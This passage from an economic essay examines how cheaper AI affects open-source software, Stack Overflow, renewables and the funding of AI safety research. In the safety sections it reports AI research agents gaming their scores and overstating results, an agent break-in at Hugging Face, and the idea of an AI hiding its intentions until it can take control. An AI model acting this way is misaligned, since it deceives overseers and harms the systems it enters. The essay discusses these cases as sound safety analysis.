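All three kinds of tool together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. Developers may adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy period, which would exaggerate these effects. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by looking at two products without AI. Commits showed no lasting rise after developers bought a GitHub subscription, but rose by 23% after they adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Busy periods therefore probably explain only a small part of the increase in commits.

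The effects shrink at each stage because people still have to test, combine and approve the code. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human work at the next, so extra code is a poor substitute for that work. Under their estimates, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10% if people did no more work at the later stages. Agents raise releases by more than this because they also take over some of the later stages.

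More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software. Apple's store added between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month before the spring of 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in the Apple, Google or Chrome stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86%. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or users have trouble finding the good ones. Most of these apps are commercial products, so they are only indirect evidence about public goods. At SourceForge, an older site that distributes a lot of open-source software, releases of new programs did not accelerate.

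### Review did not get cheaper

Maintainers of open-source projects decide which pull requests to accept and keep the software working afterwards, and their work is part of the unit cost of usable code. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that about two thirds of developers' effort goes into implementation and optimisation. If AI did all of that at no cost and the rest stayed the same, the unit cost would still be about a third of what it was.

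Some of the remaining work has grown. The study of 7,637 projects found that Copilot increased the time spent coordinating contributions by about 8%, more than it increased the contributions themselves. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) found that core contributors reviewed pull requests in more projects after Copilot's launch. Their own commits fell by about 30% relative to those of other contributors. (The paper prints 42.9%, but its coefficient of −0.357 corresponds to 30%.)

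Maintainers also receive what they call AI slop, low-quality machine-written contributions. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as slop, and found 1,786. There were at most five a month until the late summer of 2025, but more than 300 a month between May and July 2026. Only 76 projects had any, and two of those had 42% of the total. This method misses slop that maintainers closed without a label, and part of the increase may come from maintainers starting to use the word. A study of 294 projects, which Raskin and colleagues summarise, avoids this problem and found that projects received more pull requests in 2025 and accepted a smaller share.

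The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. According to Koren and colleagues, about 20% of the reports in 2025 were AI slop, some describing flaws that did not exist. The maintainers ended the payments in January 2026.

The standard theory assumes that every gift adds to the supply of the public good, but a pull request reduces supply when reviewing it takes more of the maintainer's time than the contribution is worth. Raskin and colleagues cite earlier work that describes this as a tragedy of the commons, in which each contributor gains by using a shared resource, here maintainers' attention, and together they exhaust it.

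Some projects now protect that attention by limiting who can contribute. PocketBase, for example, has temporarily closed pull requests to outsiders, as *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) reports. Outright bans on AI seem less common. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a set of project policies, of which 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

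Maintainers can also use AI to review code. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied the AI reviewer that GitHub introduced in February 2025. Maintainers who adopted it dealt with people's pull requests faster, but they also received many more. Over time, people submitted fewer, while submissions from automated accounts remained high and took longer to review than before. Most of these accounts followed fixed rules, so the result may not hold for AI agents. The study does show that making review easier can attract enough extra submissions to increase the total work.

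### Rewards can fall along with costs

Koren and colleagues model another way that AI could reduce supply. In their model, developers build a program before they know how good it will be, then publish it if they expect the rewards to justify the work of documenting and maintaining it. The rewards come from users who deal with the project directly, by reading its website, reporting bugs or buying services. With vibe coding, an AI agent selects and combines the software, and the user may not know which projects it used.

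If v is the share of use that goes through agents, and π₀ is the original reward per user, the average reward per user falls to

π = π₀(1 − v)

Agents also make existing software easier to build on, so developing a new program costs less. But the number of published programs depends only on the reward and the cost of publishing. Lower development costs bring in more programs, which compete for the same users, so a smaller fraction is worth publishing. The next table applies the model's formulas with v = 70% and Koren and colleagues' preferred parameter values.

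| Change from a world without AI | Only developers use AI | Users rely on AI too |
|---|---|---|
| Programs developed | +16% | −74% |
| Programs published | 0% | −70% |
| Average quality | +5% | −5% |
| Users' welfare | +5% | −36% |

In the second case, the direct saving in development costs is only about 12%, while the reward per user falls by 70%. Developers would start as many programs as before only if the reward fell by no more than 11%.

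Koren and colleagues prove that, even without AI, supply is below the optimum whenever developers receive less than the full value users get from their work. They do not calculate the provision ratio, but it would probably fall when supply shrinks even though software has become cheaper to build and easier to use.

The makers of Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for designing websites, may have experienced this. Its downloads have kept rising, but its creator reports that visits to its documentation are down about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue is down nearly 80%. One company's history can't show how much of the decline AI caused, because competitors or its own prices may also have mattered. Researchers would need to compare it with similar projects that AI did not affect. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024) made this kind of comparison using Copilot's launch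 in October 2021. Copilot supported Python from the start but not R, another programming language, so R packages could serve as a control group.

The predicted collapse depends on all rewards coming from direct users. The model omits people who write software because they need it, and its main version also omits companies and foundations that pay regardless of how people use the software. If v is 70%, developers would start as many programs as before if at least 84% of the original rewards came from such independent sources. Koren and colleagues think that many projects are well below this level. They suggest that AI companies could pay maintainers each time an agent uses their software, much as music services pay artists. The model describes small projects that depend on attention better than projects that large companies maintain with their own staff.

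### Public answers on Stack Overflow

Programmers have also produced a public good by asking and answering questions on Stack Overflow, where anyone can read the results. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, programmers could ask it instead. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow with its Russian and Chinese counterparts, where people had less access to ChatGPT, and with two mathematics sites, where ChatGPT was less useful. Posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6% relative to these sites. Koren and colleagues cite a later version of the study that found a fall of about 25% within six months.

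The comparison sites make this better evidence than a simple before-and-after count. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) made such a count and found 22% fewer answers after ChatGPT's release, but activity might have declined without it.

ChatGPT gave people a cheap private substitute for public answers, since nobody else can read the answer one user gets, but it did not make public answers much cheaper to produce. In Hattori's model of technological progress, cheaper private goods can likewise reduce the supply of a public good if the two are close substitutes.

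Fewer posts don't prove that the shortfall has grown, because people who can ask ChatGPT also need fewer public answers. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) found that the decline in easy questions was almost entirely in topics where Stack Overflow already had plenty of material. Difficult questions became more common. The drop may therefore mostly involve answers that AI could replace. However, public answers also help AI developers, and any estimate of the optimum would have to include that value. In 2024, for example, OpenAI made an agreement with Stack Overflow to use its content.

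Other sites did not necessarily lose activity. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) studied Reddit communities where people ask for information. Its estimate rules out a decline of more than 3.4%.

### Solar and wind power

Solar and wind power combine a private good with a public one. The owner of a solar plant sells the electricity, while everyone benefits from the emissions it avoids. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026), solar power cost an average of $44 per megawatt-hour over a plant's lifetime, the same as in 2024. Wind power became slightly cheaper, at $33 on land and $78 at sea, while hydropower and geothermal power became more expensive. Costs are now levelling off after more than a decade of steep declines.

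An earlier IRENA release, *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025), found that solar power was on average 41% cheaper than the cheapest fossil alternative in 2024. With solar at $44 per megawatt-hour, this puts the alternative at very roughly $75. An investor who cares nothing about the climate can therefore choose solar, whereas if solar cost $100, somebody would have to pay about $25 extra for the sake of the climate or because a government required it. Balkan Green Energy News (2026) reports that more than 90% of the large renewable projects completed in 2025 were cheaper than the cheapest new fossil plants in their markets.

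The world added more than 690 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, about a fifth more than in 2024. The cost figures suggest that profit could account for much of the new capacity, but they don't show how much was due to profit, policy or voluntary payments for the climate. These are difficult to separate because governments supported solar and wind power with subsidies and guaranteed prices when they were expensive, and the resulting growth helped make them cheap. Today's profits are therefore partly a result of past policy. Solar power is good evidence that lower costs can greatly increase the supply of an impure public good once its private benefit covers its cost, but it is much weaker evidence about goods whose private benefit stays below their cost.

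### Emissions targets as a substitute for the optimum

IRENA estimates that renewables avoided about 8.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Any such estimate depends on an assumption about how people would otherwise have generated the electricity, because we can't observe a world without cheap renewables. If cheap solar power also leads people to use more electricity, counting all solar power as a replacement for fossil power overstates the reduction in emissions.

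Total greenhouse gas emissions have continued to rise. The newspaper Dawn cites a United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) figure of 57.7 billion tonnes in 2024, 2.3% more than the year before. The total includes emissions from sources such as farming that cheaper electricity does little to reduce.

According to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), annual emissions in 2035 would have to be 35% below their 2019 level to be on course for 2°C of warming and 55% below it for 1.5°C. The report projects 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies and 2.3–2.5°C if countries fully carry out their pledges. The previous year's projections were 3.1°C and 2.6–2.8°C. Changes in method account for 0.1°C of the improvement, and the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement will cancel another 0.1°C.

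These targets give climate policy a public benchmark that open-source software lacks. But governments negotiated them, so they need not match the Samuelson optimum, which would also change with the cost of cutting emissions. Suppose ten countries have agreed to cut emissions by 20 units but cut only 5, when the optimum is 50. If the cost halves and the price elasticity is 1, they cut 10 units and the optimum rises to 100. Their cuts rise from 25% to 50% of the target, but the provision ratio stays at 10%.

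The optimal level of emissions cuts can't keep growing indefinitely, because countries can't cut more than they emit, except by removing carbon dioxide from the air. If clean alternatives became cheap enough for every use, the gap between voluntary and optimal cuts would eventually close, as it does in the models where people can have enough of the public good. Software and research have no such obvious limit.

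## Safety research: its price, its funding and estimates of the optimum

Companies that sell access to AI models usually charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Tokens from a model of any given ability cost far less than they did a few years ago, but they are only part of the unit cost of safety research. Funders also have to pay for computers to run the experiments and people who can tell whether the results are right.

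### From tokens to finished tasks

Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, measured how quickly the price of matching older models' scores on six standard tests fell. The price per token fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. Matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions became 40 times cheaper each year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 scored higher for 12 cents. The data end in early 2025. The fastest declines were also the most recent, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would last.

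Newer models often reason at length before they answer, which uses more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, allowed for this by pricing a complete run of each test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. But the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. Epoch AI points out that harder tasks often take more steps, and users pay for those steps each time they run the task.

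A safety team that repeats an old test on new products benefits from the falling price, but a team that needs the strongest available model to investigate another strong model may face rising bills, although it can then do research that was impossible a year earlier.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) examines the whole market instead of the cheapest model that was good enough. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token, adjusted for ability, fell by about 40% a year (uncertainty range 10% to 59%). Nearly all the fall came from new models that offered more for a similar price.

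Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, but this is weak evidence against a large decline. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu also applied to earlier months. They covered only 14 of the 87 models in a dataset that other researchers used to estimate that the cost of completing tasks had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. In September 2026 Epoch AI gave the same figure for the annual fall in AI prices.

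Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, estimates that the best models cost about 3% as much as people on tasks of the length at which the models succeed half the time. This percentage has not risen as those tasks have become longer. Since half the attempts fail, somebody still has to find out which ones worked.

### Failures that a test can score

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has tried to automate some of its safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into doing something harmful.

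Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each problem. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor and posted the score for the others to see. They repeated this for up to 48 hours. The score was the share of the gap between the model's original test results and perfect results that the method closed. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

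The best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The other eight results were in between. The methods also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the team paid human researchers $150 an hour. At these rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours. The $4 excludes the cost of the processors that train the models. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues counted both model fees and processors and reported about $22 per agent-hour (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*).

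Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours devising a method. They had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long costs about $130 in model fees.

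The comparison favours the agents because they could see a score and try again, typically about 150 times per problem, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. Choosing the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

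Chen and colleagues propose a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them. In their experiments, 30 runs that began from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents can now search for methods cheaply on problems like these, but someone still has to write a good test.

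Results on small models may not carry over to commercial ones. Wen and colleagues had nine AI agents train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The agents recovered 97% of the performance the strong model would have gained from correct answers. Two of the researchers had reached 23% after seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents' work cost about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect they applied the idea poorly.

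The later study had more success. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data that closed 65% of the safety gap in an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The released version, which had Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5 had optimised for the audit that produced these scores, so they may overstate how much safer the model became.

### Questions without a score

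Few research questions have a metric to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how language models' personas are structured and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect that a model's data have changed since its training. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits and processors for experiments for each question. The original authors then graded the resulting papers as conference reviewers would.

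They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents abandoned those hypotheses after small, weak tests and presented the negative results as findings. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

Both agents left more than half of their credits unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use the money, so cheaper tokens would not have helped them. They had to judge for themselves whether their work was good enough, whereas Chen's agents could see from a score that there was more to gain.

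Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. On one question, a different agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model. Stronger models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

In an essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith similarly expects automation to be easiest where success means improving a number, harder in ordinary experimental science, and hardest in conceptual work that people can evaluate only by thinking about it. Capability research includes a lot of the first kind of work. If he is right, automation may cut the cost of capability research more than the cost of safety research, raising the relative price of safety. He thinks automated experiments could still help with the harder work,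 for example by testing ways to supervise AI systems.

Bowkis and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, are more worried about mistakes. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that training agents to satisfy human reviewers leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents built from the same model may also make the same errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between people. Even in Chen's study, where the score came from a separate program, the team caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted a method to try to get a higher score by chance.

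As with open-source software, checking limits how far the unit cost can fall. Suppose an agent-hour costs $22 and achieves as much as an hour of a researcher's time, which costs $150. Without checking, research would cost about a seventh as much as before. If a researcher has to spend one hour checking every ten agent-hours, that adds $15 to each agent-hour, and the full cost is $37, about a quarter of the original. Even if computing were free, the cost couldn't fall below $15, a tenth of the original, until agents could take over the checking too.

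Safety research therefore has no single unit cost. A funder who looks only for cheap results will buy more work that can be scored clearly and may neglect questions that still need human researchers. The total supply of research could then grow while its mix gets worse, which is possible in Cornes and Schweinberger's model of several public goods.

### What funders spend and promise

Safety research has no equivalent of a tax record that covers every contributor. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude), cites an estimate that the world spent just over $100 million on AI safety in 2024. The post does not specify whether this includes researchers on AI companies' payrolls or the computing power they use. When a company tests its own products, it is also hard to separate safety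 research from product development.

In February 2025 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and said it expected to spend about $40 million on them. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. Both figures are commitments, not money already spent, and neither is the funder's total. They can't be combined with the 2024 estimate to make a series, because some money might be counted twice and other spending left out.

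Companies may also fail to provide the resources they promise. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and that the team's allocation had never come close to 20%.

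Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, safety's share of its computing power would have shrunk as the company grew. If a company's computing power increases tenfold, 20% of the original amount is only 2% of the new total. But when agents become more efficient, a promise of computing power has one advantage over a promise of money. The funder can't respond by cutting the budget, so all of the improvement goes into extra research.

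These figures do not show whether automation has increased spending. Impatient_Longtermist describes fairly rapid growth in funding over the past decade, most of which came before agents could do research. AI companies have also become much richer, and richer contributors give more at any price.

Incidents may also cause safety spending to rise. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security test the previous month. A company that doubles its safety budget after such an event may be responding to the danger rather than to the price of research.

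Spending by type of work could help separate these causes. A response to price should appear first in work that agents do well, such as training against known failures, while a response to the break-in should appear in security and monitoring, even where costs have not fallen. Spending on automated work could also fall while its quantity rises, because a search that costs $960 in model fees is a very small expense for a large company.

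### Jones's estimate of the optimum

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates how much it would be worth spending to make a catastrophe less likely. Impatient_Longtermist, who wrote the forum post with help from AI, summarises the argument.

American policymakers value a statistical life at about $10 million, which means that reducing everyone's risk by enough to prevent one death on average is worth $10 million. Removing a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person. For 340 million Americans, that is $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year.

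This is the most that removing the risk could be worth. The best amount to spend also depends on how much risk each dollar removes. Jones's model puts the best amount for the United States at 1% to 8% of GDP a year, even counting only people alive today. The post converts this to roughly $290 billion to $1.5 trillion. The upper figures do not match, since 8% of the same GDP would be about $2.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion is closer to 5%.

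The probability of disaster matters just as much. If AI poses a risk of 0.01% instead of 1%, removing it is worth $1,000 per person, which justifies much less spending. Jones's calculation assumes, as many AI researchers believe, that the risk over the next decade is at least comparable to 1%.

A simpler model than Jones's shows how cheaper research would change the best amount to spend. In this model, the risk is 1%, removing it is worth $34 trillion, and each unit of safety research halves the remaining risk. The country can buy fractions of a unit and stops when a little more research would cost more than the risk reduction is worth.

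| Unit cost | Optimal quantity | Optimal outlay | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 trillion | 0.24 units | $4.7 trillion | 0.85% |
| $2 trillion | 3.6 units | $7.1 trillion | 0.08% |
| $200 billion | 6.9 units | $1.4 trillion | 0.008% |

The first tenfold fall in cost makes much more research worth buying, so optimal spending rises. After the second, little risk remains to remove, and optimal spending falls by about 80%. A funder with a fixed budget buys ten times as much research after each fall. The optimal amount of research grows 15-fold after the first fall and only 1.9-fold after the second, so the share the funder buys drops by a third and then rises about fivefold.

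A company that would bear only a thousandth of the loss would buy no research in any of these cases. It would start buying only once the unit cost fell below about $24 billion. At $2 billion it would buy 26% of the optimum, and at $200 million 41%. Cheaper research narrows the proportional shortfall here because less and less risk remains to be removed. But the model assumes that research can keep halving the risk forever. If some of the danger comes from reckless developers who ignore the results, no amount of research will remove that part.

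### Thousands of times too little?

Impatient_Longtermist divides Jones's amounts by the $100 million estimate and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much as the world did in 2024. This ratio of spending would equal the ratio of quantities only if a unit of research cost the same however much people bought.

Nobody could hire 3,000 times as many safety researchers at today's salaries. If the price of research rose in proportion to the quantity, 3,000 times as much money would buy about 55 times as much research, and the provision ratio would be 1.8% instead of 0.03%. AI agents could narrow the gap between the two figures, since a company can run more copies of a model far more easily than it can train more experts, but the people who check the agents' work would still be scarce.

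The claim also depends on a narrow count of current spending. If AI companies spent another $1 billion that the estimate left out, the multiple would fall to between about 260 and 1,400. Jones's figure is also for reducing the risk by any effective means, which could include better security or slower development as well as research. A large gap remains after these corrections, but its size is too uncertain to use as a measured provision ratio.

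In a reply to the post, the commenter Midtermist12, also writing with AI, questions the $10 million value of life that Jones uses, pointing out that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save lives for about $5,000 each, 2,000 times less. Money for AI safety could therefore do more good elsewhere, even if it passes Jones's test. Impatient_Longtermist answers that Jones is addressing American policymakers, who already use the $10 million figure and count American lives.

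The objection is valid for donors who can give to any cause, but it does not rule out safety research. In a world of 8 billion people, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would prevent 80 million deaths on average. At $5,000 per death prevented, that would justify spending $400 billion. The first safety projects may well cost less than this per percentage point of risk removed, though nobody has measured how much risk a project removes. If research became cheaper, more projects would meet this stricter standard.

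Other economists would put the optimum higher. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, argued in a May 2026 speech that extinction differs from other disasters because no later generation can recover from it. Clark reports in *Import AI 459* that Leigh concluded economists should count the loss of all future welfare. Jones's lower estimates leave out future people, and including them would raise those estimates.

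### Would companies have done the work anyway?

Donors who pay for safety research may only be saving AI companies money. Some people who fund or study AI safety argue that companies do as much of this work as their commercial interests justify. If a charity pays for a project that a company would soon have done itself, the company can drop it, and the total supply of safety research stays the same.

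The standard theory supports part of this argument. In the three-actor example, only a quarter of an outside donation added to supply. Without income effects, a donation adds nothing unless it buys more than the companies would have bought themselves. Suppose a company's marginal benefit from research is 10 − Q, in millions of dollars. At a unit cost of $5 million, it would buy five units for $25 million. If a donor spends $10 million on two units, the company buys two fewer.

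If the unit cost fell to $1 million, the company would buy nine units for $9 million. The same donor could buy ten, one more than the company would have bought. The lower cost lets this donor add more research because the company would have spent less. If the company's demand were elastic enough that it spent more when the cost fell, the donor would need a larger budget to add anything.

Full replacement also requires the donor's research to be a perfect substitute for the company's. This is plausible for training methods like those Chen's agents found, which Anthropic has an obvious reason to develop. It is much less plausible for independent checks such as Kirgis's, which are valuable partly because the developer did not run them. People who make the argument also exempt methods for verifying treaties and ambitious research with no near-term commercial use. Crowding out at American charities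 is a poor guide here because much of it came from reduced fundraising.

In a second version of the argument, minor disasters serve as warnings. When an AI system causes one, companies become more careful and governments may impose new rules. Safety work that prevents the disaster also prevents this reaction. If companies always let safety slip until something goes wrong and then improve it, donors who fund safety work can delay the warning without making AI any safer in the long run.

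The break-in at Hugging Face fits the first step, in which an incident gives companies a stronger reason to spend on safety. It does not establish the second, that earlier donor-funded safety work would have led companies to spend less. Researchers could test the second step by checking whether, after an incident, companies increased their spending less on problems that donors had already funded than on problems they had not. They would need a breakdown of each company's safety budget by problem.

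Donor-funded safety work can benefit the public even if companies would eventually have done all of it, because it happens sooner. If a donor pays for a repair in 2026 that a company would otherwise have made after an accident in 2027, the public gains a year of protection and avoids the accident. However, the accident might have served as a warning that led to stronger rules. This trade-off does not arise for dangers that give no warning, such as an AI system that hides its intentions until it can take control. Companies would have no earlier accident to react to, so donors' work would not replace anything.

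Automated research could also remove the visible signs of a safety problem without fixing it. An agent that trains a model against a set of tests may teach it to behave well only in similar situations. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by checking their methods on tests that the agents never saw, but they acknowledge that such tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use. If the tests miss a problem, a company will see better scores and fewer incidents, and it will have less reason to pay for the research that is still needed.
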